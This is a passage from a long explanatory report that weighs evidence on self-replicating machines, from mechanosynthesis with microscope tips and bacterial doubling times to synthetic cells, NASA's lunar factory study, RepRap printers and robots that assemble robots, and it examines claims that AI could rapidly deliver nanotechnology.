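The success rate varied by step. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent), and placing another beside it worked in 71 of 73 (97 percent). Extending one of the two pairs into a four-atom chain worked in 45 of 49 attempts (92 percent), but extending its neighbour worked in only 27 of 32 (84 percent), partly because the finished chain could get in the way. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake. In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool picked up a hydrogen atom from the chip instead of leaving its carbon there.

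| | Narasimha and colleagues | Cowie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Carbon monoxide on copper | Carbon pairs on hydrogen-capped silicon |
| Temperature | 9.7 kelvin | 4 kelvin |
| Vacuum | Ultra-high | Ultra-high; below 3 × 10^-10 millibars in the earlier hydrogen experiments |
| Largest pattern | 37 molecules | 18 carbon atoms |
| Success rate | No overall figure | 84 to 97 percent, depending on the step |
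| Speed | No published total; perhaps 25 hours | No published figure |
| Control | AI chose the settings; an operator restored the tip | Researchers carried out each sequence; no reported use of AI |

These results weaken Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, at least for this reaction, because the tool released its carbon in the right place more than nine times out of ten. A self-copying machine would need to be far more reliable. Merkle's assembler could tolerate about 1.4 misplaced atoms in a billion, and a 7 percent failure rate is nearly 50 million times higher.

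Inspecting the site after every step could make up for some of the failures, because the researchers can try to correct them. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter that is sympathetic to the research, describes a simple case from *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). One operation left an unwanted silicon atom on the surface, and the researchers found it and removed it with a second operation.

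How well the tool for that job works depends heavily on the choice of molecule. According to Biostasis, the original tool sometimes left carbon on bare silicon and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out. The team changed the molecule's central atom and shortened its legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. But 100 successes in a row are still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

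Each tool also gives up its carbon only once, so the researchers then move to a fresh one. Chemists make the tool molecules beforehand by ordinary methods, and only some land upright on the surface. A self-copying system would have to make or recharge its own tools, or depend on people to deliver them.

### From a few atoms to a milligram

If the Oak Ridge pattern took 25 hours, the microscope placed about 1.5 molecules an hour. A milligram of carbon, about the weight of a few grains of sugar, contains 5 × 10^19 atoms. Placing them one at a time at that rate would take nearly four million billion years, or about 280,000 times the age of the universe. Even if the 25-hour figure were a thousand times too high, the work would still take about 280 times the age of the universe.

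Even much faster tools would have to work in large numbers. At a million atoms a second, the speed that Freitas and Merkle assume for Drexler's arm, placing a milligram in a day would take about 580 million tools working at once.

Those tools might not have to copy themselves. Chip factories already make billions of transistors on a single chip, and similar methods might produce large arrays of tips. But the earlier rebuilding example involved 100 million tonnes of material, 10^17 times as much as a milligram. Placing that much in a day would take about 6 × 10^25 tools, so proposals on this scale have the machines make more machines.

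Self-replication would not solve the problem of speed, because each tool has to be fast before copying it is useful. At 1.5 atoms an hour, building one of Drexler's four-million-atom arms would take about 300 years, and so would the first doubling.

Errors also become harder to handle as the number of tools grows. Feynman imagined many small hands wired to the same levers, which works only if they all succeed together. If a million tips made the same move and 7 percent failed, there would be about 70,000 faults, and the tips would no longer all need the same next move. Either each tip would need its own sensing and control, or the failure rate would have to be close to zero. Software would have to control the tips individually, since no human operator could attend to a million of them.

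Electron beams are another way to rearrange atoms faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* describes how scientists from the laboratory and MIT made more than 40,000 defects in a crystal in about 40 minutes at room temperature. That is about 1,000 a minute, roughly 40,000 times the rate of the copper experiment. Algorithms aim the beam to within a few trillionths of a metre, and the beam pushes columns of chromium atoms out of their usual places. Ludwig Bartels, a microscopy expert at the University of California, Riverside, who was not on the team, told Physics World that the scale was definitely beyond what a scanning tunnelling microscope could do.

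The beam rearranges atoms in an existing crystal but adds no new material. At 1,000 steps a minute, it would take about 95 billion years to make as many moves as there are atoms in a milligram of carbon. Ju Li of MIT, discussing a different electron-beam method in IEEE Spectrum's *A Faster Way to Rearrange Atoms*, suggested that beams could eventually move atoms in microseconds and that many beams could work in parallel. If so, they might approach the speed assumed for Drexler's arm, but they would still need a way to supply and bond new atoms.

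### A "Matter Compiler" that works in microns

Companies use similar language for machines that work at a much larger scale. Atomic Machines, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, came out of six years of secrecy in October 2026 with $250 million in funding and a system called the Matter Compiler. The name comes from a machine in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, according to *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026).

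Atomic Machines' system makes small devices with moving parts and features down to a few microns. A cube of diamond one micron wide contains about 180 billion atoms, so the system is precise but not atomically precise. Its first product is a power switch for data centres that carries 150 amps and opens in 50 microseconds. In *The Matter Compiler*, the company describes a factory for micro-machines but does not claim that the factory can build another factory.

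The company's work is more relevant to the role of AI. The company says its system measures and corrects every step, and its AI runs experiments on the equipment. A new design needs new software but no new moulds or masks, so the company expects development cycles to shrink from years to weeks or days. These are a young company's claims about its own product. If they hold up, they will show that AI can speed up manufacturing when each trial is quick and the results are easy to measure. Mechanosynthesis does not yet meet either condition.

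### How far AI could shorten the road

Some forecasters expect AI to deliver nanotechnology very soon after it automates AI research. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Epoch AI accepts that AI systems might improve very quickly once they do the research themselves. But it argued in July 2026 that people have given hardly any thought to how difficult particular technologies are to build, although they have thought hard about how capable AIs might become.

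The usual substitutes for such estimates are inadequate. Forecasts of economic growth are little help in predicting when any one invention will arrive. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that AI could soon design machines that do the same. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define a technology exactly, specify the number of AIs, their abilities, their speed and the equipment they control, and then estimate the time and resources needed.

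Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of by arguing that considering less capable AIs can still be informative. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. The argument is a good reason to distrust confident short timelines, but it does not show that the timeline is long, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones failed.

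A simple formula shows what an estimate would depend on. Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on thinking, programming and analysis, and that AI makes this part s times faster. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p / s)

If half of a project's time is physical work, infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace. If a tenth is physical work and AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project goes about nine times faster. Nobody has published how much of the time in mechanosynthesis is physical work, but the share is substantial. Barrera and colleagues heat their silicon samples for several hours before use, and every attempt to move an atom needs scans before and after it.

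Good ideas can also shorten the physical work. Barrera and colleagues first tried to shape silicon tips inside the microscope, which took from a few hours to a month per tip. The chip they now use needs about five minutes of intense heating, and they can clean it at least a dozen times. An AI that found more such improvements would speed up the experiments as well as the thinking.

Mechanosynthesis would still be hard to develop without testing, because small errors in a calculation can reverse its prediction. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to the tool's germanium atom has to break before its bond to silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, which suggests that the silicon bond, being slightly weaker, would break first. In the experiments, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. An AI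 that chose tools by comparing those two numbers could have rejected this tool even though it works.

More measurements would help an AI learn which calculations are reliable, and AI could help collect them by running many microscopes day and night. The inverted microscope may suit this better than the one at Oak Ridge, because heating can clean its chip and a fresh molecule can replace a used one.

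A thousand such microscopes, each making one attempt every ten minutes, could repeat all 351 of Cowie and colleagues' attempts in ten minutes and make a million in a week. That should be enough to find out which reactions work. But an error that happened once in a billion attempts would turn up only about once every 19 years, so testing a tool to the accuracy Merkle's assembler needs would also require much faster microscopes, or far more of them.

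## What living cells and biological replicators show

An *E. coli* bacterium in warm broth can turn sugar, salts and protein fragments into a second working cell in about 20 minutes, without outside direction. Living cells are the only known molecular machines that build complete copies of themselves, so they are the best evidence of how fast such machines can replicate, what they need from outside and what they can build.

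### How a cell copies itself

In Freitas and Merkle's comparison with von Neumann's design, the ribosome is the constructor, DNA is the description, and other molecules do the copying and control. Protein production begins when an enzyme transcribes a stretch of DNA into a strand of messenger RNA. A ribosome then reads the strand three letters at a time. Each group of three stands for one amino acid, which a carrier molecule called transfer RNA (tRNA) brings to the ribosome. The ribosome links the amino acids into a chain, which folds into a protein.

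The ribosome is far from a universal constructor because it makes only chains of amino acids. Proteins speed up the chemical reactions that make the cell's other materials, including its membrane and DNA. The cell also overlaps jobs that von Neumann's machine does in sequence. *The design of unit cells by combining the self-reproduction systems* calculates that an *E. coli* cell with one complete copy of its genome needs about an hour per cycle. Cells that divide every 20 minutes do so by starting the next round of DNA copying before the last one has finished.

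*E. coli* can live on glucose and a few mineral salts, from which it makes all 20 amino acids. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and can make nearly all of its own parts, whereas industry needs something like a national economy to do the same.

### Doubling times in the laboratory and in the wild

*Vibrio natriegens* is the fastest-growing bacterium known. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives its shortest doubling time as 9.4 minutes, in a rich broth that contains amino acids. On glucose and minerals, it has to make its own amino acids and takes at least 21 minutes to double. *E. coli* also takes more than twice as long on glucose and minerals, doubling in 55 minutes instead of 20.

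*V. natriegens* grows fast partly because each cell has up to 115,000 ribosomes, compared with about 70,000 in fast-growing *E. coli*. It also uses more than twice as much oxygen per gram. Laboratories have grown it to 60 grams of dry cells per litre. If a culture that dense grew at full speed, it would use up all the oxygen dissolved in the water in about half a second, so the supply of air would limit its growth.

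Outside the laboratory, bacteria grow much more slowly. Biologists can rarely watch them divide there, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, used mutations as a clock:

doubling time in hours = 8,760 × (mutations per generation) / (mutations per year)

The first rate comes from laboratory experiments, the second from wild bacteria sampled over the years, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The estimated doubling time for *E. coli* was 15 hours, about 45 times its fastest in the laboratory, with a standard error of nearly 8 hours. Across all bacteria the median was about 7 hours, and roughly 4 percent of species took more than 100 hours. The method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per generation in the wild as in the laboratory. Stress probably makes wild bacteria mutate more, which would make the true doubling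 times even longer.

| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *V. natriegens* | Rich, salty broth | 9.4 minutes at best |
| *V. natriegens* | Glucose, salt and minerals | 21 minutes at best |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | 20 minutes at best |
| *E. coli* | Glucose and minerals | 55 minutes |
| *E. coli* | In the wild | About 15 hours |
| Fastest cyanobacteria (bacteria that live on light) | Bright light, warmth, added carbon dioxide | About 2 hours |
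| Duckweed (a small floating plant) | Light and a nutrient solution | 1.3 to 4.5 days |
| Sea bacteria | Nutrient-rich coastal water | 1.1 days |
| Sea bacteria | Nutrient-poor water offshore | 2.1 days |
| Microbes in rock fluids, 250 to 270 metres down | Natural fluids in Oman | Days to years |

The figures for sea bacteria come from *Determining growth rates of heterotrophic bacteria from 16S rRNA gene sequence-based analyses*. Landry, Freibott and colleagues (2024) hung bottles of seawater from drifting floats off California. Where deep water rose to the surface near the coast, it contained hundreds of times as much nitrate as the water offshore, but the bacteria divided only about twice as fast. Different species dominated the two places, and those offshore are suited to scarce nutrients. The number of bacteria offshore hardly changed, because they died or were eaten about as fast as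 they divided.

Such estimates are still uncertain. Oceanographers long assumed that bacteria in the central oceans took about a week to double, but the Max Planck Society's *Marine bacteria duplicate at different rates* reports that the most common kind divides almost ten times faster than expected. Growth underground is slower. The rock-fluid figures in the table come from *Microbial growth rates captured using Raman SIP* (2026), which measured how quickly single cells took up a heavy form of hydrogen from water. *Hydrogen stable isotope probing of lipids demonstrates slow rates of microbial growth* (Caro, 2023) also used heavy hydrogen and found slow growth in soil.

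Growth depends on whichever ingredient is scarcest relative to what the organism needs. In the open ocean this is often nitrogen, phosphorus or iron, and *Microbial diversity of co-occurring heterotrophs in cultures of marine picocyanobacteria* notes that laboratory cultures of ocean cyanobacteria contain high concentrations of all three. The limit may be oxygen in a crowded tank, and it is light in a pond covered with duckweed. At *E. coli*'s laboratory rate, one kilogram of replicators would take about 12 hours to reach 100 million tonnes, the mass in the earlier rebuilding example. At the bacterium's rate in the wild, the same growth would take 23 days, even if no replicators died and food never ran out.

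### Minimal cells

To find out how few parts a self-copying cell needs, biologists have removed genes from a living cell and tried to assemble a cell from separate molecules.

The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States took the first approach with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and already has a small genome. Its researchers divided the genome into eight segments, disabled genes at random to find which ones the cell could do without, and built a new chromosome from the rest. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has genes for 438 proteins and 35 RNA molecules and doubles in about three hours. According to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, the functions of about 15 percent of its genes are unknown, so engineers can copy the cell without fully understanding it.

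Even this cell depends on a rich supply of food. *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells* explains that *Mycoplasma* cannot make many of the molecules it needs, so it has to absorb them from its surroundings. A cell with fewer genes can make fewer of its own materials, so it needs more of them supplied ready-made.

In July 2026, Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a cell it had assembled from nonliving ingredients. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes how it works. SpudCell is a bubble of lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes, and it contains a small genome, a DNA-copying system and a commercial mixture of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins. The researchers feed it smaller bubbles containing sugar, lipids, enzymes,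 tRNA and ribosomes. A protein on its surface attracts these bubbles, which merge with the cell and release their contents. The cell divides when proteins crowd onto its membrane until the membrane bends and splits.

SpudCell can grow, copy its DNA and divide, but it cannot keep repeating this cycle. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that it falters after about five divisions, when only about 30 percent of the cells still have the complete genome. The genome consists of several separate pieces of DNA, and nothing ensures that each daughter cell gets one of every kind. If the loss is the same in each round, about 79 percent of daughters inherit a full set each time. At that rate, the number of complete cells would still grow, from one to nearly ten after five rounds, so lost DNA alone probably does not explain why the cells falter.

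The ribosomes are probably a bigger problem. SpudCell cannot make any, so the researchers supply ribosomes from *E. coli*. These wear out and may become too sparse as the cells divide. To make its own, the cell would have to produce dozens of proteins and RNA strands and assemble them in the right order. Adamala told Science News (*No, SpudCells aren’t alive*) that this may be the hardest part of building a cell from the bottom up. In von Neumann's terms, SpudCell copies its description but cannot build its constructor. *Genetic encoding and mutagenesis of RNA droplet phenotypes* cites an estimate that a cell of this kind would need at least 150 genes just to read its DNA and make proteins.

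Researchers are making some of the missing parts separately. In *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026) built lipid bubbles with a genome encoding six proteins. The genome copies itself and makes new membrane lipids, which SpudCell receives ready-made. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford University who was not involved in SpudCell, told Youmshajekian that the field is still "pretty far away" from full self-replication.

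### DNA tiles and frog cells

Much simpler objects can replicate if people do most of the manufacturing beforehand. In 2017, a New York University group that included Paul Chaikin and Nadrian Seeman reported on small tiles folded from DNA. The replicator was a pair of joined tiles, which copied itself in three steps:

1. Each tile in the pair attracted a matching loose tile from the solution.
2. Ultraviolet light bonded the two new tiles to each other.
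3. Heat separated the new pair from the old one.

After 24 cycles there were more than 7 million copies of each original pair of DNA tiles. The number of pairs multiplied by about 1.93 per cycle on average, close to perfect doubling. But the pairs could not make new tiles. People had to fold those from strands of DNA, and also had to switch the heat and light on and off.

Replicators of this type also need the right mixture of ingredients. Sarkar and England (2018), in *Design of conditions for self-replication*, simulated a simple chemical system with 14 kinds of molecule and 180 possible reactions. The probability of self-replication was

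p_sr = p_acc × (1 − p_loss)

where p_acc is the chance that the mixture contains a self-copying cycle with access to its raw material, and p_loss is the chance that side reactions drain that material away. If too few reactions are fast, no such cycle forms, and if too many are fast, side reactions use up the supply. The best mixture lies between these extremes. This is a toy model, but it suggests why a replicator that feeds on whatever is around would be hard to design.

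Xenobots are small moving bodies made from the cells of frog embryos. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard put a dozen of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Within about five days, the larger piles grew the beating hairs that xenobots use to swim. They could then push together piles of their own if the researchers added more loose cells.

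The first xenobots were round, and their replication stopped after at most two generations. An AI program searched through simulated shapes and found that a C-shaped body would gather cells better. With that shape, replication lasted up to four generations. Xenobots can also repair themselves. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that they closed cuts that went halfway through their bodies within 15 minutes.

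Some developmental biologists object that a xenobot is an ordinary piece of embryonic frog tissue, neither engineered nor a robot. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston accepts that this view has merit but considers it too narrow. The greater weakness for manufacturing is that a xenobot only gathers cells into a pile, and frogs made all of those cells. The experiment does show that AI can improve a replicator's shape in simulation and that the improvement can work in a real dish.

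### AI-designed proteins as a first step

In 1981, Drexler proposed a route to nanotechnology that would use the cell's machinery without redesigning the cell. A laboratory can order a strand of DNA and put it into bacteria, whose ribosomes then make the protein it encodes. The hard part was choosing the sequence, because a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and very few would do any particular job.

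AI has made this search much easier. A diffusion model, a type of program also used to generate images, can gradually turn a random arrangement of points into a plausible protein shape. Another program proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold checks them. Researchers then make the best candidates in bacteria and test them.

Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the next machines would bring reactive molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres and join them into components. Other machines would assemble these into larger components, and each generation could use harder materials. He expects design to be the main obstacle at every stage, and the speed of progress to depend on AI.

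The first stage is convincing, since AI can now design proteins that work. The later stages are less certain. Harder materials lack an archive of measurements like the one AlphaFold was trained on, and no organism makes hard components to a designer's specification, the way bacteria make newly designed proteins for testing. Jones's question of how soft machines would build hard ones is still open.

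### Could a clever designer improve on cells?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superhuman AI could take these later steps quickly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in less than a day. Because algae exist, such machines are possible, and they argue that a good designer could make much better ones.

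Evolution searches slowly and in small steps. By one estimate, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and 94 percent of such mutations die out first. Evolution is also bad at making several changes at once, which an engineer could simply do. If a device needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five.

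The other reason is that proteins are weak. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness suits evolution, because a slightly altered protein often still works, but a designer doesn't need it. To show what stronger materials could do, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Freitas's paper design for an artificial red blood cell. It would store oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres in a diamond or corundum shell a micron wide, and would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

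To get from soft machines to hard ones, the designer would have ribosomes make proteins, use the proteins to make tiny tools, and use the tools to build with stronger materials. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is mainly an intellectual problem and do not expect the experiments to take long, though they concede they are guessing.

Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves from simple ingredients, and evolution has missed many good designs. But the argument is weaker for machines that are both stronger than cells and able to reproduce. One comparison used to support it is with aircraft, which can carry ten thousand times as much as a bird. But aircraft cannot make more aircraft, and their parts come from factories and mines all over the world. Engineers have generally beaten biology by giving up self-replication, so these successes do not show that one machine can have both advantages.

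Natural selection in bacteria also acts most strongly on copying speed. *V. natriegens* already doubles in close to the minimum time that Mehta and Kondev roughly estimated from physics, so a replicator using similar chemistry in water may not be able to go much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines like those in *Nanosystems* could double every hour and grow from sunlight and air. Sunlight could support that rate only if the machines formed a film weighing less than about 100 grams per square metre, according to the earlier energy calculation.

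The step from protein to diamond has no precedent in nature. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an arm for placing atoms is useless until complete, so evolution could not have built one gradually. That is a good reason not to treat the arm's absence from nature as evidence that it wouldn't work, but it also means that cells offer no evidence that it would.

### What cells cannot build

Smalley objected that enzymes are limited by working in water. His objection also applies to whole cells, which live at temperatures far below a furnace's. Cells grow useful materials such as wood, bone, shell and silk, and wood already provides much of the world's housing, but no cell makes structural steel, window glass or computer chips.

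Cells also cannot carry large electric currents. Even seawater, which conducts better than the fluid inside most cells, conducts about 12 million times worse than copper. A channel of seawater would need a cross-section of about 12 square metres to conduct as well as a copper wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre. Motors, power lines and data centres need metal wires, which cells do not grow.

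Cells could still help make these things indirectly. Some bacteria already help mining companies extract copper from ore, and engineered cells could produce fuels, plastics and chemical feedstocks. Ordinary factories would then turn the materials into wires and machines. The cells would multiply quickly, but the factories would still limit how fast the whole economy could double.

### Bricks that grow

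A living brick is the closest thing to a test of self-replication in construction. In 2020, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder mixed cyanobacteria with sand, gelatin and nutrients in a mould. The bacteria grew using light and carbon dioxide, and they deposited calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, which helped bind the sand. The brick was about as strong as a weak cement mortar.

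The researchers then cut a brick in half and added fresh sand, gelatin and nutrients to each half. The surviving bacteria multiplied, and each half became a full brick. After three generations, one brick had become eight.

Drying makes the bricks stronger but kills most of the bacteria. At 50 percent relative humidity, only 9 to 14 percent of the bacteria were still alive after 30 days. That was enough to start another generation, but a wall meant to keep growing or repairing itself would have to stay damp, which would make it weaker.

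Only the bacteria copied themselves. People supplied about seven-eighths of the material in the final eight bricks and did all the cutting, mixing and moulding.

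## Larger machines that copy themselves or build in groups

Engineers have also tried to build self-copying machines large enough to see and handle. Like the living bricks, these have depended on people for most of what goes into each copy. In *RepRap*, a report on a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) wrote that a complete replicator must be able to make parts from raw material (self-manufacturing) and join them into a working copy (self-assembly). They wrote that nobody had yet built a machine that could do both without help. The best-known attempts do one or the other.

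### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed plan for a machine with both abilities came from NASA. In 1979 one of its working groups considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while 100 tons of machinery that first made more machinery would take less than 20. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, pushed for further study, and four members of a 1980 summer study designed a self-replicating factory.

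*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that could copy itself. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the ground into basalt slabs. Mining robots would bring soil to a chemical plant that extracted the useful elements. Other machines would cast these materials into parts, trim them with lasers and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

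The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The study's best-known forecast, output of a million tons a year after ten working years, therefore refers to 20 calendar years. It also assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one, so that it can start contributing sooner. If each factory built its own copy alone, output after ten working years would be only 51,200 tons a year.

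The team acknowledged that its numbers were crude. Its estimates for the mass of the parts-making equipment, the section self-replication most depends on, ranged from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tons, a 150-fold difference. Over a working year, the nominal power supply of 1.7 megawatts comes to about 540 megajoules per kilogram of new factory, more than 50 times what bacteria use.

The study was most careful about closure of materials. For each chemical element, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

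R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 percent. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so a factory that was just 0.1 percent copper would need 75 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. The same soil can supply every element, so the total is the largest amount that any one element requires.

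A factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for full closure, and one that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984. But in every case the team examined, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90 percent closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth.

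Having the right elements is much easier than making the right parts. The closure of 90 to 96 percent mentioned earlier came from studies of space factories that did not replicate, and the NASA team never compiled the full list of parts it would have needed to calculate a figure for its own design. It did work out when such a list would come to an end. Suppose a factory has P kinds of part, and that making each one requires, on average, m new kinds of part for the extra machinery. Those parts need machinery too, so the total is

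P + mP + m²P + … = P / (1 − m)

The list doubles in length if m is 0.5, becomes ten times as long if m is 0.9, and never ends if m is 1 or more. It does end for industry as a whole, but Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

The team expected to import microchips, along with other "vitamin parts". It allowed about three tons for making electronics on the Moon but left the details to a separate feasibility study. A complete description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card, though the card would also have to come from Earth.

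A later plan includes imports from the start. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes remotely operated equipment that at first can make only some of its own parts, then gradually becomes able to make the rest. Its simple model suggests that 12 tons landed over about 20 years could be enough.

NASA's team also proposed a practical way to begin, in three stages. In the first, a computer-controlled arm would assemble another arm and computer from ready-made sections. In the second, it would assemble them from smaller pieces, such as chips, motors, bearings and gears. It would not build the machines that make those pieces until the third stage. Frosch left NASA in 1981, and the agency never funded the programme.

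### A printer that makes its own brackets

RepRap, a project Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in England, began with a printer that made parts for people to assemble. The printer melts plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers to form solid objects, including many of its own brackets and fittings. Bowyer compared this to the relationship between flowers and bees, with people helping the printer reproduce and the printer making them useful things in return.

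The first copy was working on 29 May 2008. The original printer had printed all of the copy's plastic parts except a belt tensioner, which the copy made for itself in about 20 minutes. The copy was as accurate as the original because both have adjustment screws, which a person had to set using measuring tools that the printer could not make.

RepRap makes 48 percent of its own parts, according to Jones and colleagues, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73 percent of all the pieces, and including them lowers the printed share to 13 percent. The RepRap website gives 70 percent for a later version. All of these percentages are based on the number of parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. People also supplied the plastic and assembled the machine.

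In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) estimated that a redesign could raise the share of its own parts that the machine can make from 48 to 67 percent. Adding three printing heads, for resin, flexible plastic and a metal alloy that conducts electricity, might raise it to 94 percent. The remaining parts would include motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics.

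About 4,500 RepRap machines existed within two and a half years. If each had been made by another RepRap, that would be about 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months. But some owners made the parts on commercial machines, and companies sold printers that could make RepRap parts but few of their own parts.

Replication did not last as a way of producing printers. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reported that hardly any owners printed another printer, because a mass-produced one cost much less. RepRap did bring cheap 3D printers to many people, but ordinary factories made most of them. On Earth, specialised factories usually outcompete self-copying machines.

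### Robots that assemble robots

Other researchers have started with assembly. The LEGO robot mentioned earlier assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a more ambitious system, in which robots and structures use compatible standard blocks.

Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculated how a robot could shorten building time by first copying itself. A cube n blocks wide contains n³ blocks, and a lone robot has to carry each one a distance roughly proportional to n, so the building time grows as n⁴. If the robot first makes n robots, the time grows only as n³. If some of the robots are also larger and carry many blocks at once, they avoid most of the long trips, and the time grows as n². For a cube 64 blocks wide, n⁴, n³ and n² are about 17 million, 262,000 and 4,096.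 The calculation assumes that an automatic feeder always has another block ready.

The 2022 robots could not reproduce in practice, because the magnets that held their parts together were too weak. In *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnetic joints with solder, which the robot melts with small built-in heaters. Each joint takes about six minutes. In 2024 they reported that one robot had assembled another from eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Towards the end, the unfinished robot bent down because the first could no longer reach its top.

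The robot assembled all eight modules but did not make them. People fed in the modules by hand and connected the power, and the motors and circuit boards came from ordinary suppliers. A central computer planned the movements. This roughly matches the first stage of the plan NASA had proposed more than 40 years earlier.

The finished pair then built a small beam together. Walking was less reliable and failed 7.1 percent of the time in tests, mainly because the robot could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If that is the rate per step, a robot would complete ten steps in a row a little less than half the time. MIT News reported in 2022 that a fully autonomous system that could copy itself and plan its own work was still years away.

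*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built at Columbia University that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Each part, called a Truss Link, is a motorised bar that can change length and has magnets at its ends. Six bars can form a tetrahedron. Tech Briefs' *Robots That Eat Robots* reports that one tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill over 66 percent faster. The robots can also drop a faulty bar and attach a new one.

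"Metabolism" overstates what these robots do. *Robots eating other robots* acknowledges that they can use only prefabricated, compatible modules. They made none of their own parts, and Futurism reports that researchers remotely controlled the bars in a video of six joining together. The work is better evidence for repair by replacement than for replication.

In *Mechanical Self-replication*, Lano (2024) tried to do without ready-made modules by designing a replicator from very simple blocks. The five basic types are plain filler, temporary filler that dissolves, blocks that push, blocks that glue and blocks that sort. Lano used these to design small machines that copy a tape of instructions, sort loose blocks, put them in the order given on the tape and glue them into new machines. A complete set would need at least 19 machines and about 2,280 blocks.

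The tape would be much bigger than the machines. Lano puts it at 72,960 blocks, but at eight blocks per instruction, its 2,280 instructions would need only 18,240. Sorting is slow because a loose cube can arrive in 24 orientations and the sorter recognises only one. The greatest danger is a jam, because one blocked machine would soon stop all the others.

Lano simulated the machines individually. The simulation does not show how parts travel between them, how they get into position or what starts and stops them. In von Neumann's terms, Lano has designed a constructor and a copier but not the controller, which turned out to be much more complicated than von Neumann suggested. Even an unlimited supply of blocks that can push, glue and sort would be unable to do many manufacturing tasks.

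Commercial robot makers are closer to replication than any of these machines if the whole factory counts as the replicator. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots with 100 people supervising. Fanuc expected to employ 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce, once the plant was producing $300 million worth of goods a year. Fanuc's robots have been building robots ever since. In 2025 two American makers of humanoid robots, Figure and Apptronik, announced plans to use their robots on the lines that build them. The robots would mostly move and assemble parts, replacing some of the factory's workers but not its suppliers.

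### Why chips, motors and bearings come last

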